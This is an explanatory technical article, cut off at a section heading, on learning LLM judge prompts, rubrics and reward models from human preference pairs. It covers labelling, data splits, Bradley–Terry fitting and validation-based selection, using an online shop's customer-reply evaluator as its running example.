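# Learning evaluator and judge prompts from human preference data, with validation-based selection

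## What an evaluator learned from human preferences is

An evaluator automatically scores AI responses. It takes a request and one or more responses, and returns the score or verdict that a person would otherwise have to give. Developers build evaluators because much of what they want from an AI system can't be checked against a known correct answer. For example, no short program can check whether a reply to an annoyed customer is tactful, although most people can tell by reading it. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to build an evaluator that judges all the other responses.

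The judgements usually come as preference pairs, each consisting of a request, two responses to it, and a person's record of which response is better. Researchers write a pair as (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one.

As a running example, suppose an online shop uses an AI system to draft replies to customers, and its team wants to know whether each new version writes better replies than the last. Experienced staff read 1,000 customer messages, each with two draft replies, and mark the better reply. The team puts 500 of these preference pairs into a training set, 200 into a validation set and 300 into a test set.

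### Why people hand the judging over

The simplest reason to learn an evaluator is to save human time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good behaviour, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of the system's experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called it "prohibitively expensive" to have people supply the reward directly on that scale. Instead, they had people compare video clips one or two seconds long and fitted a model to the choices. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the fitted model supplied the reward for the rest.

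RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* reports that a language model with a single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the time and money. Matching non-experts is a modest standard in a specialised field, but a shop with thousands of replies a day could not pay even non-experts to grade them all.

An evaluator can be used to measure a system or to improve it. To measure progress, the shop's team scores last month's system and this month's on the same messages and compares the results. To improve the system, the team uses the evaluator's score as a training reward or to pick the best of several drafts before the customer sees any. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) treats these as separate things to assess, because good grading does not by itself show that a judge improves the systems it guides. An evaluator's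 bias also does more harm in training. If the evaluator slightly favours long replies, a comparison between two similarly wordy systems will still be about right, but training against it pushes the system towards longer and longer replies because length raises the reward.

### Learning weights and learning words

The older kind of evaluator is the reward model, which is trained to give preferred responses higher scores. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can tell from these weights why a response received its score.

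An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare responses. The judge prompt is the full text of its instructions: the task, the rubric, any examples and the output format. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three arrangements. The judge can pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. In each case it can also write an explanation, which a person can check.

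The rubric is the written set of criteria by which the judge is to assess responses. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning one into a number:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here s(c_k, x, y) is the judge's score for response y to request x on criterion c_k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion.

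Both kinds of evaluator can come from the same preference pairs. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat both weights and rubrics as parameters that developers can fit to people's choices. Using only 70 preference pairs, they derived a rubric that raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for evaluators. A reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B with 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. The judge needed far fewer pairs because it had already learned a great deal about good answers in its own training, so the pairs only had to steer it. The strongest reward model in the comparison still scored higher than both, at 86.5%.

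### From reward models to learned rubrics

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied earlier work on human comparisons to deep learning, using reward models to train simulated robots to do backflips and other programs to play Atari games. By 2022 developers were training chat assistants in the same way. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested whether a prompted model could stand in for human raters. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions, GPT-4's verdict matched people's in more than 80% of cases, about the rate at which people agreed with one another. Written criteria then spread from evaluation into training, a shift that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces through the following three years. Writing good criteria by hand takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 5,000 dialogues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562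 criteria. Learned rubrics are a response to this problem. Xie and colleagues derived theirs from preference pairs in 2025, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to models that work with images, using the resulting rubric as a reinforcement-learning reward.

According to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, LLM judges had become the dominant way to evaluate language models by 2026, though developers still tend to check them by raw agreement, which doesn't correct for chance matches. Learning the judge prompt from human labels is also common, at very different scales. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 human-labelled cases, 20 to supply examples for the judge prompt and ten to test the result. On those ten, a measure of closeness to the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but with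 so few cases it is hard to tell a gain of that size from luck. *SPLICE* (2026) used 400 validation examples and six judge models. Sampling several judge prompts and keeping the best lowered the judges' rank correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.049 compared with the handwritten prompt. Most research also still treats the job as one round of optimisation on a fixed set of examples, as Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps*, while a judge in daily use needs repeated attention. The tools are widely available, but a team still has to show each time that its learned prompt beats a careful handwritten one.

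### One judge, two rubrics, two evaluators

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the rubric as part of the evaluator. For a fixed judge J and a rubric r, the evaluator is M(p, x) = J(p, x; r), the score of response x to prompt p under that rubric. Changing r changes the evaluator, even though J keeps the same weights. In the paper's example, which suits the shop well, a judge working from a vague rubric ("helpful, factual, and clear") may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the policy gives 30 days for electronics.

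Changing the weights on a judge's criteria can reverse its verdict. Suppose the shop's judge gives two replies scores out of ten for accuracy and tone. The charming but wrong reply gets 2 for accuracy and 9 for tone, and the correct but stiff one gets 9 and 5. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on tone, the totals are 4.1 and 7.8, so the correct reply wins. If the weights are swapped, the totals become 6.9 and 6.2, and the reply with the invented return window wins.

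The wording of the prompt also affects an evaluator's accuracy. Xie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with several judge prompts. On RewardBench, their learned rubric gave 93.5% accuracy, while an expert-written prompt adapted from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, gave 85.6%. On JudgeBench, the expert prompt did better, with 78.6% against 75.7% for the learned rubric. A team therefore has to validate the model and prompt it plans to use together, on cases like its own. Roy and colleagues also note that a flaw in a reusable rubric can spread through a whole benchmark, data-filtering pipeline or training run.

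### How a text can overfit

Overfitting means matching accidental features of the training examples instead of the pattern behind them. The term usually refers to a model's weights, but a prompt can also overfit when it is edited to match training data. Suppose many of the shop's training pairs date from a December week when staff could hand out vouchers, and the better reply usually offered one. A prompt optimiser, which automatically proposes, tests and keeps changes to a prompt, may well add the line "prefer the reply that offers a voucher". Agreement on the training pairs goes up, but in January, when staff can no longer hand out vouchers, the judge starts choosing the wrong replies.

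Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, describe the same thing in prompts for reasoning tasks. In an object-counting task, "list each item one by one before counting" is a broad rule, while the rule that tomatoes count as vegetables is narrow because it helps only when tomatoes appear. Automatic revision tends to accumulate narrow rules as the prompt gets longer. They express this waste as length in tokens multiplied by (1 − average scope), where scope runs from 0 to 1 and measures how widely a rule applies. They can count length easily but only estimate scope, so the formula is more useful for thinking about the waste than for measuring it.

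This can do a lot of damage. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, against 62.4% for the prompt the optimiser started from. The test had only 50 questions, but a gap of 28 points is about 14 of them, too many to attribute to chance alone. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), nearly half the words in the winning prompt were a memorised answer key to training questions, yet the key earned no extra reward even on those questions. Memorised text can therefore be useless as well as a source of false gains. Both experiments optimised prompts for doing a task, not for judging one, but an optimiser that sees labelled judgements could copy them in the same way.

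### Keeping examples back

The defence is to hold some examples out of the learning. Criteria, edits or weights are learned from the training set. The validation set is used to choose among candidate versions of the judge prompt or rubric, and the test set is used to estimate quality once all choices are final.

A separate test set is needed because validation scores tend to overstate the performance of a prompt chosen with them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. Part of such a gap is selection bias, the inflation that comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The optimiser also received feedback from the validation examples here, so some of the gap may be overfitting.

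Revision can make an evaluator worse, so developers save checkpoints, which are versions of the weights or prompt text that they can restore. Returning to an earlier checkpoint after a later version proves worse is called a rollback. In the search that Lumer and colleagues ran, for example, validation reward rose from 0.672 for the starting prompt to 0.874 for the fourth candidate, then fell to 0.805 and 0.840 for two longer successors, and the search kept the fourth. That candidate beat the starting prompt by 0.079 on 500 test tasks about topics absent from the other two sets, much less than its gain of 0.202 on 24 validation tasks.

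### The procedure in order

For the shop's team, the work runs as follows.

1. Collect labels. Staff compare pairs of replies under written instructions about what "better" means.
2. Split them. The 1,000 pairs become 500, 200 and 300, with messages about the same order kept in the same set so that no answer leaks across.
3. Derive an evaluator. The team either fits a reward model to the 500 training pairs or has a language model draft a rubric from the differences between preferred and rejected replies.
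4. Revise it. The team, or a prompt optimiser, studies training pairs on which the judge and the staff disagree and proposes new candidates.
5. Select on validation data. Each candidate judges the 200 validation pairs, where one pair is worth half a percentage point of agreement. An acceptance gate, a rule fixed beforehand, lets a candidate replace the current version only if it passes a stated test. The team saves every accepted version and rolls back when it has to.
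6. Test once. The final choice judges the 300 test pairs. If the team dislikes the result and goes back to try another candidate on the same pairs, they have become a second validation set.
7. Stress it. The team writes bad replies designed to score well, and swaps the order of the two replies to see whether the verdict changes. When Zheng and colleagues tried such swaps on deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict only 65% of the time.
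8. Maintain it. The shop changes its returns policy or customers start asking about new products, and an unchanged judge can lose agreement with the staff, which Kleinkop and colleagues call judge drift. The team labels a fresh batch of recent replies and starts again from the first step.

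## Collecting the human judgements and splitting them

Before grading starts, the shop's team has to decide what staff will record. Staff could choose between two replies, score each reply, pass or fail it, or write down what is wrong with it. The decision is hard to undo, because the team can work out a choice from two scores but not the reverse.

### What to record

Pairwise choice is the usual format. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers favour it because they assume that people find comparing easier than giving absolute scores. The evidence for this is mixed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of about 10,000 pairs each. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair directly, and their agreement was 0.268 on a form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. In HelpSteer2,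 three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the scores to find each person's preference, which gave a kappa of 0.389. The requests and annotators differed, so scoring may not be more reliable, but these figures don't favour comparing either. However, *SoliReward* (2025) cites a project in which annotators scored videos and kappa fell below 0.1. It attributes this to borderline cases that annotators had to force into one whole number or the next.

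A choice between two replies also doesn't show whether either is good enough to send. If both drafts invent a return window, staff can still pick the less bad one, and the evaluator learns nothing about the shared fault. A pass or fail label records that fault. *SoliReward* reports about 89% agreement for yes-or-no checklists in another video project, but that figure doesn't correct for chance. If 90% of the answers are "yes", two people answering at random at that rate will agree 82% of the time.

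Written or spoken comments take the most time to collect. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed professional annotators as they compared replies in short conversations. A choice took just under a minute on average, and explaining it took about another five minutes. At those rates, the shop's 1,000 pairs would take 16 hours of choosing, or nearly 100 hours with explanations.

Comments take extra labour to collect, but they identify what is wrong with a reply. When He and colleagues showed an LLM judge examples of one person's past choices, adding that person's reasons raised its accuracy on the person's other choices only slightly, from 48.9% to 50.5% in a harmlessness task and from 50.1% to 53.7% in a helpfulness task. Comments may be more useful to a prompt optimiser. Lumer and colleagues found that feedback on each aspect of an answer led to a gain of 0.075 on held-out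 tasks, while a single overall number led to a loss of 0.021. Their feedback came from LLM judges, and each figure averages only two runs, but there is a plausible explanation, which is that a low score alone doesn't show the optimiser what to change. A sensible compromise for the shop is to collect a choice on every pair, a pass or fail on each reply, and reasons on perhaps 100 training pairs.

### Grading changes the grader's criteria

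Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people can't fully separate writing criteria from applying them. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for judging a system's outputs and the user edits them. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, as Python code or judge prompts. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

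Nine industry practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. Their task was to evaluate 100 outputs from a system that picked out well-known people and things in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for example, first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Unlike judge drift, it happens in the people doing the grading.

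One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. These grades would have scored well on a consistency check, even though they no longer matched the participant's opinion.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would settle the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they were grading. A study of nine people in single sessions can't establish that, but the same precaution makes sense either way and takes little work. Staff at the shop should grade a pilot batch of perhaps 50 pairs, rewrite the instructions, and then grade the same pairs again. These pairs belong in the training set, because staff wrote the instructions while looking at them. The team should also store the version of the instructions with every label, so that it can find and redo labels made under older versions.

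### Some recorded preferences may not be settled views

Collecting labels also assumes that labellers have views to report, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

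Of the 44 cases, all chosen for their inconsistency, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, where the content gave no real basis for a preference. Another 14 were classed as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Four looked like failures to read or understand the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. Because of how the cases were chosen, these proportions don't show that most ratings lack a real preference behind them. Across all near-identical pairs in PRISM rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more about 20% of the time.

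Ghafouri and colleagues report a more worrying result from PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency biases ratings in one direction, collecting more labels will not remove the bias. However, the scale could explain part of the link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also leave open whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

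They accept that people often do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But in close or value-laden cases, an evaluator may learn to copy people's reactions to wording or to the order of the replies. Held-out agreement won't reveal this if the validation and test labels come from the same people using the same screen, because those labels contain the same reactions.

Repeating some questions reveals part of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", although with so few comparisons that gap could be chance. The shop could repeat 50 pairs in the same way, and let staff answer "no real difference". It should be wary of testing only on the clear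 cases, because the judge will also have to handle close ones. Repetition can't detect that one person consistently reads "helpful" as "sympathetic" while a colleague reads it as "informative", so the team has to ask them how they interpret the word.

### When labellers disagree

People with stable views still disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight. They read samples of these pairs and found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, rather than one annotator's mistake.

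Majority vote discards all of this. In HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined scores. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and still differed by 1.34 points when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. A small panel also hides disagreement. If the shop's staff were evenly split over a pair, three randomly chosen labellers would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

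Soft labels preserve the share of people who preferred each reply. If two of three people prefer reply A, the training target for A is 0.67, and the evaluator does best by predicting that share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each reply, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A a target of 0.625. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that when people systematically disagree, the observed spread of answers is a better estimate of the truth than any one person's vote.

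Results so far are weaker than the argument suggests. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three versions of a hate-speech classifier on posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where the labellers disagreed, accuracy was 57.9% with majority labels, 57.7% with soft labels and 54.5% with a separate output for each labeller. The version with separate outputs was less confident when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, with an average confidence of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the version with majority labels. Accuracy is a slightly unfair measure here, since it counts only one answer per post as right and gives no credit for predicting a split.

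Soft labels helped in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated premise. The share of implicit cases that the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706, but the training objective changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, is less encouraging for LLM judges. A language model asked to predict the annotators' vote count did not consistently match them better than one asked for a plain verdict.

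A team can also build a separate evaluator for each person. He et al. did this with 32 annotators and 4,200 judgements. Each annotator labelled 100 pairs per task; 40 of those pairs supplied examples for the judge prompt, and the other 60 tested it. The judge first predicted whether the person had a preference and, if so, which reply they preferred. In the recommended setup, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

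The gain of 9.9 points on harmlessness is much larger than the average gains across all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of example, which were 2.8 and 1.4 points. He and colleagues also picked the best combination using the same 60 pairs on which they report its score, so that score may be inflated by selection bias. On average, the personal judges did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts each person's most frequent answer. Examples from the right person worked better than examples from someone else by 2.8 and 4.4 points, so the judges had learned something about individuals, but not enough to replace their judgements.

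The shop has one returns policy and wants one standard of service, so personal judges are a poor fit. Its staff should discuss a sample of the pairs they disagree on and clarify the instructions where unclear wording caused the disagreement. Where they still differ, the team should record the vote share. The vote share also helps in interpreting the results, because disagreement between people limits any evaluator's measured accuracy.

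### Which cases to label

The shop has far more messages than staff can grade. A random sample represents the traffic fairly, but much of the grading goes to easy cases. Active sampling picks the cases that should be most informative. In *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start with no labels and choose a small batch in each round. People score the batch, a language model compares their scores with the judge's, and the judge prompt changes accordingly.

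To choose a batch, Zhen and colleagues first measure how unsure the judge is about each case x:

U(x) = Var_temp(x) + Var_rephrase(x)

Var_temp is the variance of the judge's scores at four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Var_rephrase is the variance across five rewordings of the case. They also group the cases into five clusters by meaning and calculate the entropy H of the batch, which is higher when the batch is spread more evenly over the clusters. A batch drawn entirely from refund messages has an entropy of 0, while one spread equally over five topics has 1.61. The algorithm then gives each case a weight w between 0 and 1 to maximise

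λ·Σ w(x)·U(x) + (1 − λ)·H

where λ sets the balance between uncertainty and variety. Limits on the weights keep the batch small and every cluster represented. The cases with the highest weights go to the labellers.

Zhen and colleagues tested this on text summaries and on replies from a health-coaching assistant. Active sampling sharply reduced the judge's error after people had labelled 16% of the training cases, while random and density-based sampling needed 32–50% to reach similar accuracy. The advantage shrank as people labelled more cases, and eventually disappeared. In some runs the error rose again in later rounds, which Zhen and colleagues attribute to overfitting and handle by stopping early. Their data had only training and test sets, so a team copying the method would need a validation set to decide when to stop.

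Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) found in *Towards Spec Learning* that choosing 20 pairs at random worked better than four selection rules based on response quality in the setup they adopted, but not in the alternative setup.

Active sampling belongs only in the training set. Suppose the shop's judge agrees with staff on 85% of easy messages and 55% of hard ones, and one message in five is hard. Its agreement on real traffic is 79%. If active sampling fills half the validation set with hard messages, measured agreement drops to 70%, which is too low an estimate for real traffic. The team should therefore divide the messages into sets before selecting any for labelling, and sample the validation and test cases at random.

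### Splitting by group

Shuffling the rows of a spreadsheet and dividing them into three sets is unsafe. A customer with a late parcel may write three times, and the system may draft almost the same reply each time. If one of those messages is in the training set and another is in the validation set, the judge prompt can score well on the second because it was tuned on a near-copy. A safer split goes as follows.

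1. Choose what ties cases together. For the shop this is the order number. Lumer and colleagues used the source article behind each question, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* splits one of its datasets by prompt.
2. Find near-duplicates with different order numbers. Software can turn each message into a vector and measure how similar two vectors are. Ghafouri and colleagues used similarity thresholds of 0.9 in one dataset and 0.7 in another to find related prompts, so the team should read some matches before fixing its own.
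3. Merge the links. If message A resembles B and B resembles C, all three form one group, even if A and C look different.
4. Assign whole groups. Lumer and colleagues filled the test set first, then validation, then training. That put 254 topics in the test set and 12 in each of the others.
5. Make the assignment repeatable. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The team can hash each group's identifier and send last digits 0–4 to training, 5–6 to validation and 7–9 to test, which gives roughly the 500, 200 and 300 pairs it wants.

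Krishnan and colleagues assign each pair to a set by hashing its instruction, preferred response and rejected response. The same pair always goes to the same set, regardless of row order or random seed, so separate programs can use the data without coordinating. But changing a single character changes the hash, so near-duplicates can still end up in different sets. A pair can also move if staff reverse their choice during regrading, because the preferred and rejected responses swap places. Hashing a fixed group identifier instead avoids both problems and can be done before any labelling.

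A leak can inflate one prompt's score enough that the team chooses the worse prompt. Suppose 40 of the shop's 200 validation pairs have near-copies in training. One candidate prompt contains details from those copies and agrees with staff on 38 of the 40, but on only 120 of the other 160. Its measured agreement is 79%, but its agreement on new messages would be 75%. A second candidate contains only general rules and agrees with staff on 77% of pairs of either kind. The team picks the first prompt and gets the worse judge. If the test set has the same leak, the final test will seem to confirm the choice.

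Lumer and colleagues measured the effect of shared topics. Their optimised prompt gained 0.112 on 96 new questions about topics from its training set, compared with 0.079 on questions about other topics. They attribute the difference to general citation habits that worked better on familiar topics, though the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways. Shared topics can therefore inflate an evaluator's score even when no test question appears in the training set.

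## Fitting a numerical scorer to preference pairs

The shop's team can now fit an evaluator to the 500 labelled training pairs, which are kept apart from the rest. A reward model must give each reply a numerical score, but staff only recorded which of two replies was better, so the team needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength. It models an item's chance of winning a comparison as its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. An item with strength 3 therefore beats an item with strength 1 three times out of four.

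A neural network can output negative numbers, which can't serve as strengths. Developers therefore define the strength of a response with score r as e^r, which is always positive. If the preferred response has score a and the other has score b, then

P(preferred response wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^a leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(preferred response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

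This is the logistic function of a − b. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's.

Suppose the scorer gives 1.2 to the reply that staff preferred and 0.4 to the other. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the staff's choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. The log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.37. If staff had chosen the other reply, the predicted probability of their choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training adjusts the scorer's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

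Each pair affects the weights in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability. This factor is 0.31 for the pair above, but only 0.02 for a pair whose scores are already 4 points apart in the right direction. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the scorer gets wrong or scores almost equally. Soft labels are easy to include. For a two-to-one vote among staff, the target score difference is 0.69, while for a unanimous vote it is as large as possible.

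The scorer is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small output layer that converts the network's internal state at the final token of the response into a single number. The same network scores both responses in a pair, and the team uses the validation pairs to choose a checkpoint.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

If the scorer added 10 to both replies' scores, the difference would still be 0.8 and the loss 0.37, so the pairs don't determine the overall level of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a stronger version, in which the added constant can differ from one request to the next. For a fixed list of items, statisticians set this level by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores sum to zero.

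A reply to a refund question that scores 1.2 is not necessarily better than a reply to a delivery question that scores 0.4, because the shop's staff never compared replies to different messages. The network puts both on one scale, but their relative scores depend on how it happens to generalise. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a reply is good enough to send. If the team wants a cut-off below which a person checks the draft, it has to set that cut-off using the pass or fail labels it collected.

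Giving each reply its own free score also requires chains of comparisons to connect all the items in both directions, a classical condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) recalls. The shop's data don't meet it because each reply appears in only one pair, so the fit would keep improving indefinitely as the winner's score rose and the loser's fell. A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for other replies. But the classical guarantees then no longer apply directly, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out.

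The model also assumes that one number captures everything people care about. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions, along with consistent rankings and no differences between annotators, and notes that real preferences often violate them. If staff prefer reply A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

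### Weighting criteria that a judge has scored

A reward model needs many preference pairs, and nobody can see how a prompted judge balances accuracy against tone. A middle option is to have an LLM judge score each reply on a handful of named criteria, then fit a small model to the preference pairs to set the weight of each criterion.

The difference between two replies' total scores is the weighted sum of their differences on each criterion. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives ordinary logistic regression, with one weight to learn for each criterion.

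In the returns example, the correct but stiff reply led the charming but wrong one by 7 points for accuracy and trailed it by 4 for tone. If staff chose the correct reply, accuracy must carry more than 4/11 of the total weight, or about 36%. Hundreds of pairs with different trade-offs can narrow this range. Roy and colleagues used this method to check how well their rubrics predicted preferences. They fitted the weights to 1,000 pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and kept 250 more pairs for testing.

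In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate version on 69 writing tasks from online retail, including customer service. Three LLM judges scored each response from 0 to 10 on whichever of 37 criteria applied to the task, and simple programs handled the mechanical checks. Liang and colleagues replaced the log loss with the square of max(0, 1 − d), where d is the preferred response's weighted lead after rescaling. This loss is zero once the lead reaches 1, whereas the log loss keeps falling as the lead grows. They also ruled out negative weights, so that doing well on a criterion could never count against a response.

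They fitted one set of weights to all the tasks, then one for each category, then one for each task. They penalized each narrower set for differing from the broader one, so a task with few pairs gets weights close to its category's. On held-out requests, the task weights matched retail practitioners' choices 89.0% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the overall weights and 82.5% for equal weights. Asking the same three judges for one overall score gave 78.5%. For tasks that contributed no pairs, the overall weights still did better than equal weights, at 84.6% compared with 82.6%.

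These numbers are encouraging for the shop, but it should expect lower ones. The main experiment kept only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, and Liang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using the same held-out answers on which they report results. They also counted tied scores as errors, which probably lowered the accuracy of the single overall score most, because coarse scores tie more often.

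Weights can also come from a language model, without human labels. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that under equal weights, a response that names the wrong capital of France can beat a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They ask a model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and compute weights from the answers. This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights on six benchmarks, with two settings tuned separately for each. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once did worse than equal weights on two of the six. Fitting the weights to preference pairs makes more sense for a team that already has them.

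### Learning the criteria and their weights together

Adjusting the weights can't make up for a missing criterion. If the shop's rubric doesn't mention the returns policy, no weighting will catch an invented return window. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the pairs that the current weights handle badly to find new criteria. The name refers to the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training cases closest to it.

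They started from 36,591 preference pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset, holding out 5% for development, and ran the following loop for three rounds.

1. Propose criteria. A language model sees a request, both responses and the human choice, and writes two to six criteria that the preferred response satisfies better. The program merges near-duplicates into a shared bank.
2. Score the pairs. For each criterion, an LLM judge passes or fails each response and says which is better. Together these give a number z between −1.25 and +1.25, positive if the criterion favours the preferred response.
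3. Fit the weights. Every criterion has a global weight, and a small network looks at the words of the request and decides which criteria are relevant to it. The margin F is the sum of relevance × weight × z over the criteria.
4. Find the hard pairs. These are the pairs with F at or below 0.2, including those the evaluator gets right by a whisker. For each, a language model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some substantive way. The search keeps whichever inferior response comes closest to winning.
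5. Revise the bank. The hard pairs supply new criteria, and the program drops criteria that have little weight, rarely apply or repeat others.

In the shop's case, suppose the correct but stiff reply gets +1.25 on "states the return window in the policy" and −1.25 on "sounds warm". If relevance × weight is 0.5 for the policy criterion and 0.4 for warmth, F is 0.125. The correct reply wins, but the pair still goes back for re-examination. The fitting loss is log(1 + e^−F), the Bradley–Terry loss with F in place of the score difference. Although the method is described in terms of maximum margins, it resembles a support vector machine only in how it chooses hard pairs.

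The finished bank held 1,024 criteria. For a new request, the evaluator selects six before seeing either response, which prevents it from choosing criteria that favor a particular response. Sun and colleagues tested it on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs whose surface features tend to mislead judges. The same judge model scored 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned bank and 83.1% with rubrics that people had written for each request. The bank also worked with four judge models that were not used to build it, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

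When Sun and colleagues replaced the learned weights on the six criteria with equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Using only the top criterion for each request gave 81.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the decisive criterion for each request, and the other five seem to reduce accuracy if they can outweigh it. Leaving out the search for hard pairs lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and omitting the artificial bad responses lowered it by 3.8.

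The advantage nearly disappears on ordinary pairs. Averaged over three general benchmarks, the learned bank scored 87.2%, the same judge with no rubric 87.0%, and Skywork, a purpose-built reward model, 90.3%. On one benchmark's safety questions, the bank lowered the judge's accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8%. Only 33 of its criteria concerned safety, because the training data had few such cases. The bank also lacked a criterion for whether the response had done the task. When the task was to polish a self-introduction, the judge using the bank preferred a tidy list of suggestions to the rewritten text. Because the criteria are in plain words, a team using this method can read through the bank for such gaps, and should.

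### When a model writes its own rubric

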